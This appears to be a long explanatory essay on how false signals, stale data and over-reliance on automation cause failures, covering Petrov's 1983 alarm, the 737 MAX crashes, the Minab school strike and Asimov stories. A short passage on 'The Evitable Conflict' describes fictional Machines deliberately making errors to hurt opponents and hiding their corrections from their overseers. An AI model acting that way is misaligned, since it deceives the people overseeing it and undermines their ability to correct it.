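Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide how to respond. In 1983 the Soviet Union added a satellite system called Oko to its warning network to extend this to about 30 minutes. The satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, viewing the American missile fields at a shallow angle near the edge of the Earth. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that this angle was meant to prevent false alarms, because light reflected from clouds would be weakened by crossing a lot of atmosphere.

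Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite on watch, an air base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. Clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensor, and they were high enough that little atmosphere lay above them to absorb it. The satellite's shallow viewing angle, which was chosen to keep sunlight out of the sensor, made this reflection possible.

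Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge whether the alarm was real. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and that the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as the number of reported missiles rose. Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

Over the years he gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and a separate group of observers told him they had registered none. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all 28 or 29 checks, which he doubted a real target could have done under those conditions. If the checks all examined the same satellite data, they were not independent, and a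 bright enough reflection could have passed every one.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites, which matched the alarm. It also says that poor weather prevented visual confirmation, which is hard to reconcile with the observers in his BBC account. Either way, he had little evidence that the alarm was false, and he knew he was right only when no missiles arrived. He later put the odds at 50–50, and in an interview that the Sun Journal printed in 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

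Petrov made a difficult and correct judgement at a time of great tension, when Soviet intelligence was using RYAN to look for signs of a surprise attack, but the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. Chatham House notes that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch once it was under attack, not on a warning alone. A confirmed alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. His superiors may also have known of the alarm already. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) states that an alert had gone to the general staff automatically, while Forden and colleagues call this only possible.

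### One vane on the 737 MAX

In the missile alarms, a false signal could not launch a weapon without human action, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, a false signal moved the aircraft's controls directly.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some rare conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too steep. The aircraft has a vane on each side to measure that angle, but AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that MCAS relied on only one at a time. AVweb also reports, citing The Seattle Times, that after the US regulator had approved the system, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 and did not report the change.

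Bellamy (2019) traces the false signal on the first aircraft to a repair. After the captain's display wrongly showed speed and altitude flags on a flight of 26 October 2018, maintenance staff fitted a reconditioned sensor with a 21-degree error. On 29 October the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The false angle repeatedly set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down each time. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation.

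The second vane, on the other side of the aircraft, provided independent evidence, but MCAS did not use it. The pilots could see conflicting instruments and feel the nose going down, but according to The Phnom Penh Post, neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond to an unexpected movement within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air crew took longer and that Boeing's assessment had not considered repeated false activations.

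On 10 March 2019 another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Its pilots had also struggled against MCAS. Albright (2019), writing as a pilot, warns that the attention to Boeing's design may obscure the need for better pilot training. The Indonesian investigators also faulted training and maintenance. However, a crew can be expected to recognise a failure quickly only if they have been told the system exists.

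### Two out of three

Comparing the two vanes on the Lion Air aircraft would have exposed the fault, because their readings probably differed by about 21 degrees, but it would not have shown which vane was wrong. A system with three sensors can follow the majority.

Suppose each sensor fails with probability p during a flight, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two sensors fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

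P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 3 failures in 10,000 flights. One sensor alone would fail 100 times in 10,000, so voting reduces failures about 34-fold. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate for sensors that measure a quantity, because when one reads far too high and another far too low, the middle reading is still right. It also leaves out failures of the device that counts the votes, which would raise the rate.

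The larger risk is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up. Suppose three sensors decide by majority vote, each fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that affects all three at once, such as ice or a workshop's faulty calibration tool. The shared cause then has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, with p = 0.009, produce a wrong vote with probability 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ = 0.00024. The total is about 0.00124, or 12 failures in 10,000, so voting reduces failures 8-fold, compared with 34-fold if all failures were independent.

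Ten of those 12 failures come from the shared cause, so adding sensors hardly helps. A majority vote among five would raise the benefit only to 9.9-fold. Better sensors wouldn't add much to the benefit of voting either. If each sensor failed once in 1,000 flights, a vote among three would be 334 times as reliable as one sensor if the failures were independent, but only 9.8 times as reliable if a tenth of them were shared. With a tenth shared, the benefit can never exceed tenfold. Correlated errors similarly limit the benefit of averaging.

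The command posts' screens were weak backups for one another because they depended on the same source. In 1979 they all displayed what NORAD's computers sent, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. In June 1980 they again depended on one device, but a chip in it put 2s into different messages at random, so the screens disagreed. If the chip had written the same number into every message, the staff would have lost one of their three reasons to doubt the warning.

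Engineers guard against common causes of failure by using different kinds of components. American missile warning relied on two physical effects, the heat of a rocket engine and the radar echo of a solid object, because few things other than a missile produce both. After the June alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic so that it could see the American missile fields from two very different angles. Another satellite in the original type of orbit might have caught the same sunlight, but Forden and colleagues point out that at least one of these two views would always be free of reflections.

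How many sensors should have to agree depends on whether a false alarm or a missed event is worse. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing is happening and misses 1% of real events, with all errors independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Act if either of two sensors gives an alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Act only if both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
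| Act if at least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

SAC's old instruction to alert the bombers on any indication was an "either" rule. That was defensible for starting engines, because SAC could easily reverse that step and would lose any bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived. The same rule would be reckless for launching a weapon. For MCAS, the "both" rule looks much better than relying on one vane. A false activation could bring down the aircraft, whereas the handling problem that MCAS corrected arose only in rare conditions, so it would seldom matter if MCAS switched itself off because the vanes disagreed.

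### What the people knew

American officials took some reassurance from the human response to the false alarms. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system's design let human judgement override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 people had correctly evaluated false information from the system's electronics, and that the country had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

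People did catch the errors. But in 1979 and 1980 they did so mainly because they could see data that the false display left out. An empty sensor display is evidence against an attack only if the sensor would have detected one by then. The measure of its strength is the ratio

P(no detection | attack) / P(no detection | no attack)

Suppose working satellites would miss a launch of 200 missiles one time in 100, and an officer initially puts the probability of an attack at 50%. If the satellites never give a false alarm, an empty display is 0.01 times as likely with an attack as without one, so seeing it lowers the officer's probability to about 1%. A computer could do this comparison as well as a person if it received both sets of data.

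Petrov's ground radars were much weaker evidence. In the first minutes they could not have detected a missile whether or not one was coming, so the ratio was close to 1 and the lack of a detection should hardly have changed his mind. He relied more on general knowledge of how the United States would probably fight a war and how unreliable the satellites were. Programmers could have given the computer a rule about the number of missiles, but as Chatham House observes, they cannot anticipate every situation. The rule would also have failed in 1979, when the screens showed a full-scale attack because the test data simulated one.

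Petrov was standing in for a sick colleague that night. He had trained as an engineer and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He told the BBC that his fellow officers were professional soldiers taught to obey orders and that any of them would have raised the alarm, so by his account the outcome depended on who was on duty. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, would also have made them more likely to raise it.

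Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September 1983, other Soviet officers had made the opposite mistake when a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace because of an error with its autopilot. According to Chatham House, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American surveillance aircraft and picked up the airliner instead when the two crossed paths. A fighter pilot reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, a possible sign of a civilian flight, but this raised no doubts on the ground. He received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died.

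False nuclear alarms that ended well are also a biased sample. If one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no one left to study it, so nearly all the alarms available for study are ones that somebody caught. Even without this bias, the successes in 1979, 1980 and 1983 would be weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. A safeguard that worked only 37% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

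Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. None led to a disaster, but the conferences mostly tested the staff's routine work of interpreting sensor detections. They are therefore poor evidence of how the same people would handle an unforeseen fault.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the false alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed on 3 June, a Soviet training exercise launched four submarine missiles, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches, so the staff could not have cited empty direct displays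 as a reason to dismiss the alarm. War would still have been far from certain, because senior people had many more decisions to make between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

Aviation offers a fairer sample because investigators study crashes as well as recoveries. The Lion Air aircraft also had control problems on the flight before the crash, but that crew landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists factors from the Indonesian report, including that the aircraft's log did not record that the stall warning had shaken the control column continuously or that the crew had used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The next crew flew the aircraft without that information and crashed. Someone who studied only the earlier flight might conclude that pilots could cope with a false signal to MCAS.

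## Out-of-date and unconnected databases: the Minab school strike

The false missile alarms and the 737 MAX crashes began with equipment that produced false values, but nobody has reported a malfunction in the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a building that US planners had apparently selected as a target. According to officials, the reference database for American targeting still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The entry was a stale record, since it had once been true.

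### Public evidence and unnamed officials

A Reuters investigation, published by TimesLIVE as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), used satellite data, photographs and video to trace at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long that ran through the school and the IRGC compound next to it. At least one of the weapons was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Reuters found no other strikes within 5 km during the first three days of the war, which suggests that someone chose these buildings specifically.

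The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. ProPublica notes that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command (Centcom) ran the American campaign, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

Counts of the dead range from 150 to nearly 200. Reuters quoted Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, who said that 150 students had died, and the Iranian Red Crescent, which gave a total of 175. Aydogan (2026), summarising a CNN report, says Iranian state media reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. But in November Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report based on Iran's Press TV, gave 168 as the total, including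 123 children. At some point 168 seems to have gone from a count of children to a count of all the dead. Bloomberg also gives at least 123 children, among more than 150 dead. The figure of 123 children therefore looks like the firmest, although both reports may depend on the same Iranian list.

The causes are much less certain, because nearly everything known about them comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom, who reportedly submitted his findings in April. In May Cooper said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by mid-October officials intended to hold the report until after the November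 midterm elections at the earliest.

The elections have passed, and the report has apparently not appeared. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not said what caused the strike. The House's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way. In early December senators were still seeking changes to other parts of the bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

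Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had also skipped a review it almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), would have gone through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace this review and keep out agencies that had a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA is responsible for the database that held the out-of-date entry. But CNN's sources said both reviews could have taken place at the same time, and commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the results.

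### A base with a school inside it

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base as part of the same compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's September investigation, says builders had apparently finished the dividing walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

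Local people confirm the building's earlier use. The Insider's *What bastard builds a school inside a military base?* found six Telegram commenters whose older posts showed that they lived in Minab. It concluded that the school stood in a former IRGC building. One of the residents said there was an IRGC munitions warehouse behind it.

The entry was therefore no longer true for one building but apparently still true for its neighbours. This kind of change is easier to miss than the closure of a whole base. An analyst who checked whether the IRGC was still in Minab would have found that it was, and might have assumed that the entire entry was correct. The school also belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, so even a search for its owner could have led back to the military.

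Evidence that the building was a school was easy to find. Reuters found a school website with dozens of photographs of the children and their activities, a local business listing, and recent satellite images showing playground markings. Any of these could have provided an independent check on the American database.

### MIDB and its unfinished replacement

The American military gives each potential target a "basic encyclopedia" number and assigns an agency or command to keep the intelligence under that number current, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. The official record is in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry.

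*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a June Bloomberg article that ran in the Los Angeles Times, describes the database. In 2020, GAO auditors wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, which automates more of the work, but the transition is years late and both systems are now in use. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

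The same doctrine makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Comparing the two lists will catch a known school that someone has put on a target list by mistake, but it cannot catch a school that the database records as a military facility, because the stale entry that puts the building on the target list presumably also keeps it off the no-strike list.

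Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. Former officials told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. The work took more than a year. At that pace, updating 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken months.

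Targeting staff were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017. An official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that after specialists enter a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. This leaves much of the checking until there is least time for it.

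### The 2019 note

According to people familiar with the investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool for remarks on intelligence. The tool had no link to MIDB, and the information never reached commanders. Bloomberg reported in June that at least two such tools have historically lacked this link. The hospital pharmacy that kept an old weight of 82 kg had the same fault on a smaller scale.

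People reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody changed the entry. Senator Kaine's office's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026) states that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Such a review adds little if the reviewers consult the old entry and old images. It may even do harm by giving the mistaken entry a more recent date.

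The New York Times reported that targeting officials used images that nobody had updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that the images did not show the school. That would date the images to early 2019, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed the painted walls and the pitch. Either the military's images were older or less clear than the reports suggest, or someone looked at them and missed these features. Newer images would have solved only the first problem.

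### Alerts that commanders set aside

In July CNN cited three sources who, in Aydogan's summary, said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly as the war began. According to Cohen, two sources said the reason was "expediency". Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the IRGC site beside the school. Analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first, and had not yet updated it for every fixed site.

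That order of work is understandable, since a missile launcher can move within an hour and a building usually keeps its use for years. But fixed sites are also easy to list as targets years ahead, so a campaign's opening targets may include many sites whose records analysts left until last.

An age alert is also weak evidence that any one target's record is wrong. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year used earlier, about 90% of ten-year-old records are still correct, so a commander who investigated the alerts would usually find nothing wrong and might come to regard them as a nuisance. But about 96 of every 1,000 such records would be wrong. The alerts would have been a good reason to check the list, even though they could not show which entry described a school.

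Bloomberg's September investigation differs somewhat from the account of CNN's sources, who described commanders seeing warnings and overriding them. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven, the software they used to plan strikes, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and were reassured when no warnings appeared. It was not clear why they expected Maven to do this. Both accounts could be true of different people or different programs. Better alerts would help staff who had none, but would do little about commanders who were willing to ignore them.

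Commanders had another chance to check the target. American doctrine provides for "target vetting", in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. The step is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process. Reviewers who vetted the target properly would probably have had to address the 2019 note, if they could see it.

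### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to analyse drone and reconnaissance images automatically, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. The Maven Smart System that the military used in Iran is much broader. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls it a data-fusion and decision-support program. The system, made by the American data company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other intelligence.

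For a fixed site like the one in Minab, the reports suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Analysts enter the site in the reference database, often years in advance.
2. Planners use Maven to draw up a target list from the database and adjust it for priorities such as distance or the probability of destroying the target.
3. Maven suggests how to carry out each strike, including the munitions and fuel.
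4. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the proposal, and a commander decides.

Drawing up target lists once took staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. The IRGC's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so a site recorded as one of its facilities was a natural candidate. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World.

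Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Albergotti's Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), says Claude scans and summarises documents. Reader Supported News says planners can also use it to generate target lists, and The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of the available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school.

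The difference between summarising and suggesting matters for judging how much the military relied on the model, but less for this error. A language model that summarises or ranks database entries cannot detect that a building has become a school unless someone gives it newer evidence or tells it to look for some.

### More targets from the same records

US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later struck 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). An official told the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets possible per day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000, as TechYes (2026) recounts.

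Faster analysis does not make the records any older, so the share of stale entries on a list stays the same. What rises is the number of wrong targets, and it can rise faster than the number of targets if the number of reviewers does not change. Suppose that

wrong targets struck per day = q × (n − d × m)

where n is the number of targets proposed each day, q is the share of them that are now civilian, m is the number that reviewers have time to check properly, and d is the share of wrong targets that a proper check catches.

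| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed, if q = 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Targets checked, if reviewers can manage 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong targets caught, if d = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Wrong targets struck | 0.02 | 1.82 |

With these invented inputs, a tenfold increase in targets produces a 91-fold increase in mistaken strikes, from one every 50 days to almost two a day. Spreading the reviewers' hours evenly over all 1,000 targets would give the same result if spending a tenth of the time on each target made them a tenth as likely to catch an error.

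The model treats each day's targets as new, which was only partly true in Iran. Centcom had kept a list for years, and the reviewers in the example could have checked 1,000 old entries in ten working days before the war. But officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Newswav reports that hundreds of new locations were also added to potential target lists in the weeks before. The lack of checking beforehand was therefore a bigger problem than speed on the day of the strike. Maven could have helped, because staff can use the hours they save on drawing up a list to verify it.

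Nobody can work out the true rate of such errors from Minab, because a missile that hits an empty warehouse no longer in military use attracts no investigation. Counting one school among more than 1,000 targets gives a rate of about one in a thousand, but leaves out any errors of that kind.

### Human error, reliance on AI, and staff cuts

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. In mid-March Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the humans who analyse satellite images and build target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the Pentagon responsible and recalls earlier cases, including a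 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, two years before Project Maven began.

Semafor's explanation of where the error came from is persuasive, and Reuters did find the school in a business listing. But AI could have helped only if someone had used it to check the target. According to the same article, reviewers would normally send a target for automated image comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Reviewers with an old entry and old images would have been unlikely to notice one.

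By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and staff cuts. These officials had better access than Semafor's sources, but they were also anonymous, and military officials may find it convenient to partly blame a contractor's software.

The two accounts agree that the errors began with a stale entry, but differ on how much Maven contributed to its going uncorrected. The repeated reviews after 2019 suggest that people could miss the mistake even without the pressure of an imminent war. But reviewers in the last days had the strongest reason to look closely, and those who thought the software was checking for old data had less reason to check for it themselves. Reliance on Maven was therefore probably a contributing cause, but not the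 origin of the error.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

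Palantir has been more willing to associate itself with the campaign's achievements. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reported that in March the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" with technology and AI. This doesn't contradict the company's position on data, since a supplier can speed up an operation without owning the records behind it. But if Palantir's contract left the government to detect stale data, and some government staff were relying on Palantir's software to do it, the task could easily go undone. Palantir was in a good position to notice the misunderstanding, because it had staff at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Whether either side has a legal duty to check the data is a separate question,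 although UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams removed another possible check. After a drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration had expanded these teams, which map civilian life around a target and propose less dangerous ways to strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Centcom's team went from 10 members to 1. According to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department had systematically failed to implement its civilian-harm policy.

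No one from Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A review would have had a better chance of doing so than rechecking the target record, because a team that maps an area's schools and homes starts with civilian sites and may not need to rely on the military entry.

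### The re-review function

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a proposed target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function looks for anything that would disqualify the target and flags errors "that human review may have missed". It had already caught some anomalies, the person said. According to The Yeshiva World, this was one of dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the system. The military also added more intelligence from public sources and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

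The public sources are probably the most valuable addition. If the function had compared only the documents already attached to the Minab entry, it might have found them consistent, since they could all date from when the building was part of the base. If its inputs had included the school's website and business listing, it would have had evidence that contradicted the entry. The function could have used the 2019 note only if Maven had been connected to the tool that held it.

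"Some anomalies" is very weak evidence that the function works. To judge it, one would need to know how many stale records it misses and how many correct ones it flags. Its benefit also depends on whether staff keep vetting the records themselves. Suppose the function catches 80% of the records that describe a place now in civilian use, and human vetting catches 90%. If both are used and their errors are unrelated, only 2% of these records are missed. If staff rely on the function and stop vetting, 20% are missed, twice as many as with human vetting alone. Such reliance is a realistic worry, because some of Centcom's staff reportedly trusted Maven to flag old data before it had such a function.

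Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. When it flags a building as a probable school, a person still has to change the entry in MIDB. Otherwise the warning will stay in Maven, as the analyst's warning stayed in another tool in 2019, and planners who use MIDB without Maven will still see the building listed as a military facility.

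## People who report, choose and correct the data

In the Minab case, an analyst noticed a change, but the correction never reached the official record. The opposite can also happen, when people correct data and tell nobody. Isaac Asimov built a short story on this idea, "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Earth and its allies have just defeated an enemy civilisation, the Denebians, and Multivac, the vast computer at the centre of the war effort, gets the credit. Three of the men who worked with it then confess to one another:

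- John Henderson, the chief programmer, thought the incoming data unreliable. In a phrase that Literariness quotes from the story, he juggled them "until they looked right".
- Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, knew that Multivac was short of staff and spare parts and no longer worked properly, so he adjusted its results by intuition.
- Lamar Swift, who led the Solar Federation, did not trust the reports that reached him and made his decisions by tossing a coin.

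### Corrections that nobody recorded

Henderson and Jablonsky each had good reason for what they did. A programmer should not enter figures he knows to be wrong, and an interpreter should not present a broken machine's answers as sound. Keeping quiet was also reasonable. Tearle explains in *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* that both men expected to lose their posts if they criticised Multivac. Their replacements might have entered the bad data unchanged.

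Corrections that would each be right alone can produce an error when combined. Suppose that field reports count only 80% of the enemy's ships, and that all three men know it. The enemy has 1,000 ships, so the reports give 800. Henderson divides by 0.8 and enters 1,000. Jablonsky assumes that Multivac received the raw figure, divides by 0.8 again and passes on 1,250. If Swift does the same, he will plan for 1,563 ships, which is 56% too many.

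Leaving the figure alone does not solve Swift's problem. If nobody has corrected the 1,250, the enemy has 1,563 ships. If one man has corrected it, the enemy has 1,250, and if both have, the enemy has 1,000. A short provenance note beside the figure, giving the original value, the change and who made it, would settle the question.

Henderson's method in the story is worse than dividing by a fixed number, because he changed the data to fit his expectations. He was most likely to alter the reports that surprised him, which may have been the most valuable ones. Multivac's results would then partly reflect Henderson's opinions while appearing to be an independent check on them.

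Unrecorded corrections also make later evaluations of the machine unreliable. Someone who compared Multivac's advice with the outcome of the war would conclude it worked well, although the decisions came from coin tosses. A hospital could make the same mistake if its pharmacists fixed a dosing program's errors without recording them. The program would appear to have an excellent safety record, and managers might decide they needed fewer pharmacists.

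### What Swift's coin costs

If Multivac recommends an attack as often when attacking is wrong as when it is right, its recommendations carry no information, and Swift loses nothing by ignoring them. He can then rely on what he already knows about the enemy instead of flipping a coin. If that knowledge makes one of two options right 70% of the time, he would be right 70% of the time by always choosing that option, compared with 50% for a fair coin, a difference of about 20 right answers over 100 decisions. A weighted coin that picked the better option 70% of the time would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

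A recommendation can also carry some information and still not be good enough to change the decision. Let *a* be the probability that the recommendation is right, whichever option is in fact the better one. When it contradicts the option that Swift favours at 70%, the odds that his own choice is right are

0.7 × (1 − a) to 0.3 × a

These odds are even when *a* = 0.7, so he should change his mind only if the recommendation is right more often than that.

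| How often the recommendation is right | Swift's best policy | How often he is then right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Do the opposite of what it recommends | 80% |
| 50% | Ignore it and choose the option he favours | 70% |
| 60% | Ignore it and choose the option he favours | 70% |
| 80% | Follow it | 80% |

The coin is right 50% of the time in every row. Swift's main problem is not knowing which row applies, because he doesn't know what Henderson and Jablonsky changed. Asking them would have helped him more than any rule for choosing.

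In Tearle's reading, Swift used the coin when even human judgement could not settle a difficult choice. If the odds really are even, tossing a coin loses nothing and saves time. An enemy also cannot predict the result, but that justifies using a fair coin only when the options are about equally good. Tearle also suggests that the coin, like Multivac, let Swift avoid responsibility for hard decisions.

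### Machines that expect disobedience

Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the world. Stephen Byerley, the world co-ordinator, notices small economic errors. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are disregarding the computers' instructions.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that disobedience would not cause such errors, because the Machines treat it as data. If a manager tends to depart from his instructions, the Machine allows for this in the next ones. She concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to do slight harm to their opponents' careers so that they can go on looking after humanity.

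The Machines can do this because they can compare what they told people to do with what people did. Multivac had no such record of Henderson's changes. Yet the Machines keep their corrections secret to avoid angering people, which leaves Byerley as badly off as Swift. Byerley can't tell whether a wrong figure comes from a fault, sabotage or a Machine's plan. Calvin's explanation fits the facts, but it would also fit almost any other error, and he can't test it.

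A real system that allowed for unreliable sources would need at least four kinds of information:

1. A lasting identity for each source, even if only a code number, so that its reports can be compared over time.
2. What the source originally reported, and every later change.
3. The truth, for enough past reports to show how often the source is wrong and in which direction.
4. Which sources share information, instructions or reasons to exaggerate.

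The truth is often the hardest to get, particularly for rare events, but statisticians can sometimes manage without it. Suppose three sources answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each has a fixed chance of being right, whatever the true answer, and their errors are independent. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of source i, and aᵢⱼ the share of questions on which sources i and j agree. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). This rearranges to

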